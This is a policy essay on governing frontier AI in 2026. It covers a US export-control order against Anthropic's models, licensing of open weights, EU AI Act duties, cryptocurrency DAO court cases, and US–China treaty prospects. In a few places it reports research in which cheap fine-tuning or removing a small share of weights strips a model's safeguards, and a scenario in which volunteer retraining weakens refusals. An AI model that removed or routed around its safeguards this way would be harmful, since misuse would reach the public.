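The first ground suits a letter well, since the statute mentions informing a person. But the text, as FindLaw reproduces it, covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", through a process that includes public notice and comment and is meant to involve several agencies. Kessler told a House committee in July that no interagency review had happened and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). He may have meant the second ground, because section 744.22 does not call for interagency review. A challenger could still have argued that nobody had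 properly identified Fable 5 as a technology to control.

Under the second ground, a fear of Chinese military intelligence could justify keeping a model from users in China, but the letter also applied to a programmer in Toronto. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but they found no precedent for using that worry to restrict every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

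Applying for a licence might not have helped Anthropic much. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* states that officials review applications under section 744.22 "with a presumption of denial". Negotiating with Lutnick was probably the only realistic way to get the models back.

### Whether using a model from abroad is an export

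Both grounds depend on Anthropic having exported or transferred something the regulations control. When a person in Canada uses Fable 5, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay on servers Anthropic controls. The user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer.

Under the regulations' "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, because it reveals nothing about the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls treating a reply from Fable as a release "a considerable stretch", because an ordinary user never sees the model's weights, design or code.

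BIS had also taken the opposite position for years. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on its website, it did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, says the House thought the bill necessary because the controls have not traditionally covered such use. The House's vote counts against the government's position, though legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency already claims.

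Commerce could reply that access does leak technology, because a rival laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of this practice, called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares the answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that a model's answers likewise shouldn't count as a release just because a rival could use them to copy the model.

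Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers might qualify, such as instructions for equipment used in cyberattacks. This would justify controlling dangerous answers, but Lutnick restricted the models as a whole. To defend that, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop such answers, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

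Export law fits a model's weights better than any other part of it. But a control on weights alone would not have affected the public, who never receive them. It would have affected foreign researchers at Anthropic, possibly including some the company needed to fix the problem. The legal authority was therefore weakest for ordinary users, the people officials were worried about.

A court might have settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. Legion employs Canadian developers who work from Canada, and it called the harm from losing Fable 5 "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026) reported that Legion claimed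 a contractual right to use the model and said the order exceeded the government's authority under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that the model's answers were informational materials, which Congress has protected from certain economic sanctions.

Legion dropped its claims after Commerce withdrew the order, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026). Because no judge had ruled on them, the government can still claim the power, and the next company to receive such a letter will have to decide whether to obey it without knowing if it is lawful. Most would probably obey, because wrongly refusing could bring criminal penalties and a model is worth most in its first weeks on the market.

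### Anthropic's four commitments

When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic published four commitments to the government:

1. It will give designated government partners early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside them.
2. When it learns of a significant way around its safeguards, or a significant pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly and notify the government. It will also share the new safeguards it builds in response.
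3. It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide a "significant" amount of computing power.
4. It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

No law required Anthropic to promise any of this, and some of it was not new. For nearly two years, the company had worked with the government on testing models before release. Amodei had written that month, before the letter arrived, that the government should have the power to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He would probably have agreed to much of the list anyway.

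But Anthropic could not easily refuse. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentioned the company's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" just before announcing the exemption. People who spoke to Wingrove and Metz said officials had told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that the two sides reached an agreement on new safeguards. Bove points out that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would worry about a company whose products the government could switch off. It would be too strong to say that the government dictated the four commitments, but Anthropic's best products had been offline for more than two weeks, and it was in no position to offer very little.

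Anthropic's four commitments are a pledge in form. Anthropic did not say how many days "early access" would last or how much computing power was "significant", and nobody could sue if it broke them. They have more force than most pledges because Commerce could send another letter. But that force doesn't depend on what Anthropic promised, since Lutnick could just as easily send a letter to a company that had kept all four commitments.

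### A request to OpenAI, and the Defense Production Act

OpenAI received no public order, but it changed its plans too. On 26 June, the day of the partial exemption, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release. Officials approved access customer by customer, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026). The Next Web noted that no American company had released a frontier model this way before. The 2 June order provides only for officials and developers to choose early partners together, under a framework that was not yet due from the agencies.

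OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" and said it should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend networks. No one can know whether OpenAI would have agreed without Anthropic's example two weeks earlier, but a request is harder to turn down when the official making it has just shown what can happen to a company that refuses.

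The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, could support other orders. It lets the president require companies to put government orders ahead of other customers' when national defence needs them, and to supply information about their industry. Biden relied on the act for his 2023 order on sharing safety test results. In the dispute over military use, Hegseth threatened to use it for the opposite purpose, to make Anthropic supply its model with fewer restrictions. A government could use the act to demand test results, but it is less clear that a power over supply and information could keep a dangerous model off the market.

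### Anthropic's objection and the government's reply

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company said the directive met none of those standards and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It added that applying the same test to every developer "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

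Others shared the concern about secrecy. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick to explain his legal authority, technical evaluations and review process, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Some observers suspected that officials had singled Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and Hegseth, who was already fighting the company over military use, publicly celebrated the order. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether an emergency order is justified or motivated by a grudge.

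According to Rozenshtein, Trump's adviser David Sacks replied that the order was a reluctant last resort, issued after a credible partner had demonstrated the flaw and Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks accused the company of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". According to Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, Kessler told Congress in July that the restrictions rested on national security concerns and were a step towards objective standards for reviewing frontier models across the government.

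Sacks's argument is serious if his facts are right. A company that has just launched its most valuable product is a poor judge of whether to recall it, and a three-month hearing is no use against a flaw that hackers could exploit within days. But although urgency explains why officials might act before giving full reasons, it doesn't explain why they had offered no official explanation six days later, when Duncan (2026) reported on the House members' letter. A statute could allow an immediate suspension and still require the government to give its reasons to a judge within days. California's panel has since proposed a similar approach, in which a developer could challenge a shutdown order after it takes effect.

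Export law is also poorly suited to safety, because it concerns foreigners. The June order protected Americans from misuse by other Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals and to review their access controls. If developers do the same, they could obey the next letter by blocking only foreigners, and American criminals would keep their access. A letter also works only while the developer can still switch the model off, so it can't stop people from using an open-weight model they have already downloaded.

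## The case that no one can sign for open-source developers

Pledges, contracts and emergency letters all need somebody who can carry out what a government asks. Some supporters and some opponents of open release agree that nobody can do this for everyone who uses and alters open models. They reason as follows:

1. The people who work on open models have no common employer and belong to no common organisation. A body that wanted to sign for them would need authority from each one, as the case of the Kansas contractors suggests, and nobody has a list of whom to ask.
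2. A maintainer decides what goes into one repository but cannot make promises for the people who copy it.
3. Nobody can recall weights once strangers have saved them on their own machines.
4. A contributor who rejects a project's new safety rule can take the last copy from before the rule and continue from there, which programmers call forking. A vote binds only the people who stay.

Released model weights are hard to recall. When unofficial copies of Meta's Llama model appeared online in 2023, Meta sent takedown requests to the sites that hosted them, but gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the requests, according to Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. A developer also can't reliably keep its promises by building safeguards into the weights. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which removing 3% of a model's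 weights could disable its safeguards.

These difficulties mostly begin after a model is released. Until then, one developer, often a company, usually holds the only copy. Meta or Alibaba can promise not to publish a particular model, and a government can hold the company to that promise by any of the methods described so far. The argument that no one can sign is much stronger for the volunteers who modify a model after its release.

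### Opposite conclusions from the same facts

Defenders of open release conclude that governments should stop trying to control who has a model. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argued in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that licensing and surveillance of models would probably fail, and would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to have them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments could not enforce a policy of keeping models from people who would misuse them. They recommended resilience, which means strengthening the defences an attacker has to get past. In an earlier essay they pointed out that a phishing email can look exactly like an innocent one, so a developer can't train a model to refuse only the harmful request.

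Other researchers conclude that governments must act before release, because they will not be able to act afterwards. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues accepted in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that open release had brought large benefits, but they thought some models likely to arrive soon would be too dangerous to publish. David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, called in 2024 for a pause on new open releases until their developers met a set of safety requirements.

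In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, discussed staged release, in which access widens as the developer studies the effects. It also discussed requiring an agency to approve a model's licence before the weights were released. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and not restrict open weights for the time being.

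Resilience needs nobody's signature, which is a practical advantage. A hospital that repairs its software is safer from every attacker, including those using models from developers who never promised anything. But repairs take time, and there may not be enough of it to respond to some dangers, such as a new pathogen. People who favour withholding weights can also point out that a company that was too cautious can publish later, but it can't undo a reckless release. However, withholding weights denies outside researchers access and gives a few companies more power. It also fails if any capable developer publishes a similar model, so its value depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

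### Licences as contracts with strangers

A developer who publishes weights can try to attach safety conditions to the model through a licence, as open-source developers attach conditions to their code. Copyright law forbids copying without the owner's permission, and a licence grants that permission on conditions. Anyone who copies the work while ignoring a condition infringes the copyright, even if they have never dealt with the owner. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that an open-source licence could impose enforceable conditions of this kind.

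Some model licences use the same method to restrict dangerous uses. Meta's Llama licence incorporates a list of prohibited uses, as do the Responsible AI Licences that cover models such as BLOOM. Responsible AI Licences and Google's Gemma licence require anyone who passes on the model to pass on its licence too, so in theory every later recipient is under the same limits as the first.

Most popular models have no such limits. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face carried permissive licences, mainly Apache 2.0 and MIT. Only 21.2% had a model card (the page that describes a model to its users) that referred to an acceptable-use policy. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but it releases most of them under Apache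 2.0 and does not mention the policy in their model cards. Apache 2.0 grants such broad rights that Chae and colleagues think it would often override a separate policy. Developers can't solve this by adding restrictions to the licence if they want the Open Source Initiative to approve it, because the Initiative's definition of open source forbids discrimination against any field of use.

Even the stricter licences may not hold up in an American court, because copyright may not protect a model's weights. No court has settled the question. Copyright requires a human author, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that weights have one, since engineers choose the data and the training method but an automated process sets the billions of numbers. Copyright also excludes methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning an input into an output. Copyright does protect object code,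 but Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different because a compiler produces object code from a program that people wrote, whereas nobody writes the weights.

If copyright doesn't protect model weights, people don't need permission to copy them, and a developer can't threaten to withdraw that permission. The developer then has to rely on contract law, which binds only the people who agreed to the terms. Suppose a student accepts the terms on Meta's official page, downloads a Llama model and uploads it elsewhere without the terms. Meta might have a contract claim against the student, who probably has little money, but not against a fraudster who downloads the student's copy.

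The claim against the student could fail too, because federal copyright law overrides some contracts that try to recreate copyright where none exists. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York applied this rule against Genius, a site that had tried to use its terms of service to stop Google from copying song lyrics that Genius didn't own. Other appeals courts are more willing to enforce such contracts. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on harmful uses to do better than bans on building a competing model, since a judge can see a ban on fraud as protecting the public.

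In late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms, although people were openly using Stable Diffusion, an image model, to make sexual images of others without consent. Developers have a reason not to sue, because many of them collect training data from websites, sometimes against the sites' terms, and a ruling that strengthened such terms could be used against them.

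Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to prohibit harmful uses directly. A public official could then sue the person who misuses a model, whatever licence came with it. San Francisco's city attorney has sued the operators of websites that used altered open models to make sexual images. California's AI Transparency Act, which concerns the labelling of AI-generated content, relies on both contract and statute. Developers must require licensees by contract to keep a system's ability to mark its output, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee has removed this ability. The act itself then requires the licensee to stop using the system.

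### Who counts as the provider in Europe

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on a "provider", a person or body that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, even for free. But the model must reach the market "in the course of a commercial activity", according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), so a hobbyist who publishes a model may not be a provider. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

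According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, open-source providers do not have to appoint a representative in the EU or write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify for these exemptions, they must release the model free of charge under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

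European legislators spared small open projects some paperwork, but none of these exemptions applies to a model with systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 operations). The provider of such a model has the full set of duties even if it gives the weights away.

The guidelines also cover models developed by a consortium. The coordinator is typically the provider, although the consortium itself may be, depending on the facts. This rule suits a group of universities with a lead partner and a grant agreement, but it is harder to apply to forty people who know each other only by usernames. In that case, the Commission would probably look for whoever controls the account that published the model.

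People who modify a model rarely become its provider, because the modification has to use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If they can't find out how much that was, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*. A modifier above the threshold normally has to document only the changes and the new training data, but if the original has systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties that apply to such models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

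### A company, a volunteer group and a host

Suppose a Canadian company trains a language model with 6 × 10^24 operations and, as part of its business, publishes the weights free of charge under an open-source licence. Volunteers who met online use another 3 × 10^21 operations to retrain the model to write better code. The retraining also weakens the model's refusals. The volunteers upload the result to a hosting site run by another company.

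The Canadian company is a provider because its model was trained with more than 10^23 operations, the threshold the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models. The model is below the threshold for systemic risk, so the open-source exemptions apply. The volunteers would become providers only if they used more than 2 × 10^24 operations, about 670 times what they used. The host doesn't become the provider by storing a model that others uploaded, although it has duties under other EU law as a hosting service.

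If the company had used 3 × 10^25 operations, its duties would grow considerably, but those of the volunteers and the host would not change.

| | Original trained with 6 × 10^24 operations | Original trained with 3 × 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Copyright policy and summary of training data | All the duties of an ordinary provider; also notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and security |
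| Volunteers | No duties as a model provider | No duties as a model provider |
| Host | No duties as a model provider | No duties as a model provider |

In both versions, nobody has a provider's duty to test the volunteers' model. The threshold for modifiers is based on how much computing they used, which is easy to count but a poor measure of danger. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which less than a dollar's worth of retraining, through OpenAI's own customisation service, produced a version of ChatGPT with no safeguards. The company with the larger model must assess foreseeable risks, so before release it would presumably have to consider that others might remove its safeguards. After that, the AI Act probably puts no pressure on anyone to prevent the volunteers' version.

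The Act applies again if somebody uses the modified model in a regulated product. A firm that uses the model to build a tool for screening job applicants would have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems once they take effect. None of these rules would deter a criminal who runs the model at home, though ordinary criminal law still applies.

### Software stewards

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for hardware and software, takes a different approach to open source by creating a role called the open-source software steward. *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* (Rybczynska, 2025), written for the Eclipse Foundation, which itself hosts open-source projects, describes stewards as organisations such as foundations, non-profits or companies that support a project without directly selling it. The software must also be intended for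 commercial use. According to CRA Experts' *Open source and the CRA*, the law does not apply at all to a hobby project with no revenue, paid support or sponsor.

A steward must write a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and the proper handling of vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit). It must also cooperate with the authorities and report severe incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are already using. These duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 24 CRA*.

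The European Commission confirms that authorities cannot impose administrative fines on stewards for breaking the Cyber Resilience Act. A commercial manufacturer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, according to BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's Obligations for Open Source Software*. If a steward neglects its duties, the authorities must require it to correct the failure. This leniency makes sense because a foundation that faced a €15 million fine for supporting free software might well stop supporting it.

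The steward gives officials a contact, which most open projects don't offer. But it is responsible only for its own policy and reports, and it cannot make commitments for the programmers it supports. Many projects will not have a steward. *OSS and the CRA* (2025), guidance from the open-source security group OpenSSF, tells maintainers that they do not become stewards by default and that a mature project may have none.

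The stewards' duties also concern vulnerabilities, and a model that gives good advice on breaking into a bank may have none, since it is working as built. To use stewards for AI safety, legislators would have to add duties about misuse, such as a duty to tell the authorities when a project's model turns out to have a dangerous ability. A foundation could make such a report without controlling its contributors.

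### When courts find someone to hold responsible

Two American cryptocurrency cases show how courts have dealt with software that its makers said nobody controlled. In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, sued over a service that let people trade digital tokens with borrowed money. A company called bZeroX first ran the service. In 2021 its founders transferred control to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), in which token holders vote on how to run the software. The CFTC alleged that the founders had promoted the transfer as a way to escape regulation.

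The agency argued that the voting token holders formed an unincorporated association, a group that a court can treat as a party even if it is unregistered. Because the DAO had no address, the agency delivered the lawsuit through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. Judge William Orrick accepted this method, and the agency also served the two founders as token holders. In June 2023 he ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and to shut down its website. Nobody had appeared in court to defend the DAO, so the ruling is weaker authority than one made after full argument.

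*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* reached the opposite result. Some users of Tornado Cash, which mixes cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't trace it, sued after the Treasury sanctioned it. The dispute was about Tornado Cash's smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that run automatically when someone meets their terms. According to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, a district court agreed with the Treasury that Tornado Cash was an entity and that the decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) behind it had an interest in the smart contracts because they earned revenue for the DAO.

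A federal appeals court reversed that decision in November 2024. The law let the Treasury block "property", and the judges held that property must be something a person can own. 600 Camp's *What is “property”?* (2024) explains that nobody, including their creators, could change, remove or control these programs. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) stresses the court's distinction between these programs and those that an operator can still update or disconnect.

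The two decisions are compatible. Ooki's token holders could still vote to change the service, so there was a group that could be sued and could comply with a ruling. No one could stop the disputed Tornado Cash programs. The appeals court did not absolve the developers of responsibility for their own conduct, and in August 2025 a New York jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. He challenged the verdict.

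An active open-source AI project resembles Ooki in some ways. It may make regular decisions and have administrators whom a court could order to take down its page. Weights that thousands of people have downloaded are closer to the Tornado Cash programs, because an order to the original developer would not affect the copies. But unlike a smart contract, which runs on a shared network, a downloaded model runs only when someone supplies a computer. This helps governments because somebody is always operating the model, though investigators may struggle to find out who.

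### Code as speech

An American law that required permission before publishing weights would also face the objection that publishing code is speech protected by the First Amendment. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, made this argument in the 1990s when export rules required him to get a licence to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed that source code could be protected expression and found the licensing system unconstitutional. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never produced a decision. Another appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

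The government can still restrict some protected speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. A government could defend a ban on publishing a model with strong hacking abilities in the same way. It would have to show that the ban served an important interest and did not restrict much more speech than necessary.

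Weights may have a weaker claim to free-speech protection than source code, which programmers write and read to exchange ideas. Nobody reads billions of numbers for their meaning. Weights also lack a human author, which casts doubt on copyright in them and could count against a free-speech claim too. Henderson and Lemley leave the question open, noting that the Constitution may require a different degree of human control than copyright does. A developer could argue that choosing what a model learns and how it answers expresses a view.

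The objection is strongest against a licence that officials can refuse before publication, because American courts are especially suspicious of such controls. It is weaker against a requirement to test a model or report an accident, although companies sometimes object to compulsory disclosure too. An export letter like Lutnick's, sent to a company about to publish its weights, would closely resemble the system Bernstein challenged. Publication would also weaken the letter's legal basis, because the export regulations largely exclude software and technology that anyone can obtain freely.

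A Chinese laboratory that publishes weights from China needs no American permission, so Congress would have to act against the Americans who download the model or the sites that offer it to them. The downloaders could then raise their own free-speech claim, because the Supreme Court held in a 1965 case about communist literature sent from abroad that Americans have a right to receive foreign publications.

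## The case that only agreements between states can cover everyone

No regulator has authority over both American and Chinese developers, so people who favour a treaty conclude that each government must bind its own developers and promise the other governments that it will. Unlike the industry, a state has recognised authority to make such a promise, and its laws can cover volunteers as well as companies.

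Supporters of agreements between states add that national rules may not last without promises from other countries. A government that makes its own companies slow down risks giving the lead to foreign companies, so it will want similar promises in return.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

More than 1,200 employees of rival AI companies made part of this argument in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026 that thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. In their view, every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world has no tools for coordinating a slowdown. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

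The letter's signatories included Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. By one count that thezvi quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's. The comments collected in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) show why many signatories wanted governments involved. "We can't do this unless everyone does," wrote Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic. Others mentioned antitrust law as an obstacle to coordination between American laboratories. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought those laboratories could coordinate fairly easily and worried more about an arms race with China.

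The letter is weaker support for a treaty than its list of names suggests. It doesn't mention a treaty or call for a slowdown yet. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed but hoped the tools would not be "expansive or excessive", and Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate power in a few hands. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, complained that the letter was "softpedaling". The employees signed for themselves, and the two companies did not promise any particular conduct in their endorsements.

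### The two steps that give a treaty force

States apply a treaty to companies in two steps. A state first accepts a duty towards other states, normally by ratifying the treaty, which means formally confirming its consent after any approval its constitution requires. It then makes the duty binding at home, usually through a law that sets out who must comply and what happens if they don't. Some countries' courts can apply a ratified treaty directly, but a treaty requiring states to regulate AI developers would nearly always need a domestic law, because someone has to name the regulator and set the penalties.

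Suppose the United States and China ratify a treaty under which each must ensure that independent experts test every model trained with more than 10^26 operations before release. China changes its rules, but Congress passes no law, and an American company releases an untested model. The United States has broken the treaty, so China could protest or, if the breach were serious enough, suspend its own obligations. But the company has broken no law, and neither government could fine it for breaking the treaty. If Congress had passed a law requiring the tests, an American regulator could have penalised the company.

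### The Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The Framework Convention (Council of Europe, 2024) aims to make the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States must adopt measures to identify and reduce risks and, where appropriate, require testing before a system's first use. They must also set up independent domestic bodies to oversee compliance.

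The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's main principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". The state has to declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it later.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces three such declarations. Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private companies. The EU will do the same through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. States that choose other measures have a lot of discretion. According to an explanatory report from the Council of Europe (2024), the duty doesn't necessarily require new legislation, and states may use administrative and even voluntary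 measures. If the United States ratified, the Trump administration could therefore try to present the White House Accord as its appropriate measure. Other states could dispute that, but the convention provides only for settling disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means.

The convention does not cover national defence, and a state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The July attack on Hugging Face might fall under that exception if the agents had obtained people's private data, but a laboratory's ordinary training and testing would not. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) expected the exemptions for most private activity to limit the convention's effect.

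The convention is not yet in force, so it binds nobody. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU, but only the EU had ratified it, in May. The EU is not a member of the Council, so at least three of the next four ratifications must come from members. The convention would then enter into force after a waiting period of at least three months. If the fifth ratification came on 10 January 2027, for example, it would enter into force on 1 May.

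Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) attributes the delay partly to the parliamentary votes and legal reviews that ratification can require. Governments may also be wary of the conference of member states that would start work once the convention was in force, since it could gradually build shared expectations about what the text means. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that governments get credit for supporting a binding treaty before they have to change anything. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed must still not defeat a treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify, but this falls well short of a duty to regulate developers such as OpenAI.

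China took no part in negotiating the convention, so it can't sign it. Once the convention is in force, its members could invite China to join, but only if they all agreed.

### Who can commit the United States

An American president can make an international promise in several forms, which differ in who must agree to them and how they affect companies.

| Form | Who must agree for the United States | Effect on American companies |
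|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators present | Usually none until Congress passes a law |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and a majority in both houses | Congress can impose duties in the same law |
| Sole executive agreement | The president | Only what existing law or the president's own powers allow |
| Political declaration | The president or an official | None |

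In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court confirmed that a treaty can bind the United States internationally without being enforceable in American courts, and that the president can't make such a treaty enforceable alone. A treaty on AI would also need 67 votes if every senator were present, so at least 11 Republicans would have to join the 56 Democrats in the new Senate. An agreement that Congress approved by ordinary legislation would need only about four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that usually end a filibuster. Legislation is therefore the more realistic way to impose duties on companies, though Trump would have to support the agreement.

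If Trump acted alone, he could promise China whatever his officials can already deliver, such as sharing the results of voluntary tests or using export controls in a certain way. He couldn't promise that every American developer would submit its models for testing, because no federal law requires that.

A sole executive agreement might have more effect on U.S. states. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California insurance law because it conflicted with the foreign policy behind executive agreements with Germany and other countries. The administration could try the same argument against California's AI rules if they interfered with an agreement with China. But in *Medellín* the Court read such precedents narrowly, as applying to agreements that settle international claims.

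Political declarations are the easiest kind of agreement for states to reach. The United States and China both joined the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which recognised that advanced models could cause catastrophic harm but created no legal duties for either country or its companies.

### Who can commit China

China has fewer internal obstacles. The State Council, the country's cabinet, negotiates treaties, and the standing committee of the national legislature ratifies the important ones. The Communist Party leads both, so President Xi Jinping's agreement would almost certainly be enough.

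China also already has officials who could carry out the domestic step. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public in mainland China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under a technical standard, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

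Those 31 risks mostly concern political content, discrimination, unfair business practices and personal rights, so a model with dangerous hacking abilities could still pass the tests. The rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, and it is less clear how they apply to a laboratory that only publishes its models' weights. Still, Chinese regulators could add tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons to a testing system that companies already use, while the United States would first have to build such a system.

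In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, also signed safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body with close ties to the industry ministry. They promised to set up safety teams, have testers attack their models to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, be open about what their models can do, and research the risks of advanced AI. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), noted that these promises resemble the commitments made in Seoul. But the Chinese text lacks the Seoul promise, which Zhipu had already made, to hold back a model whose risks exceed a set threshold.

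The alliance did not commit its other members, and the signatories face no stated penalty. But because the ministry was involved, a Chinese company may reasonably expect officials to notice if it ignores the text. Whether they would act is uncertain.

### The dialogue announced in September

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, and their governments then announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, along with a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, instead of "AI". Both governments promised another exchange, the White House by November and Beijing in November.

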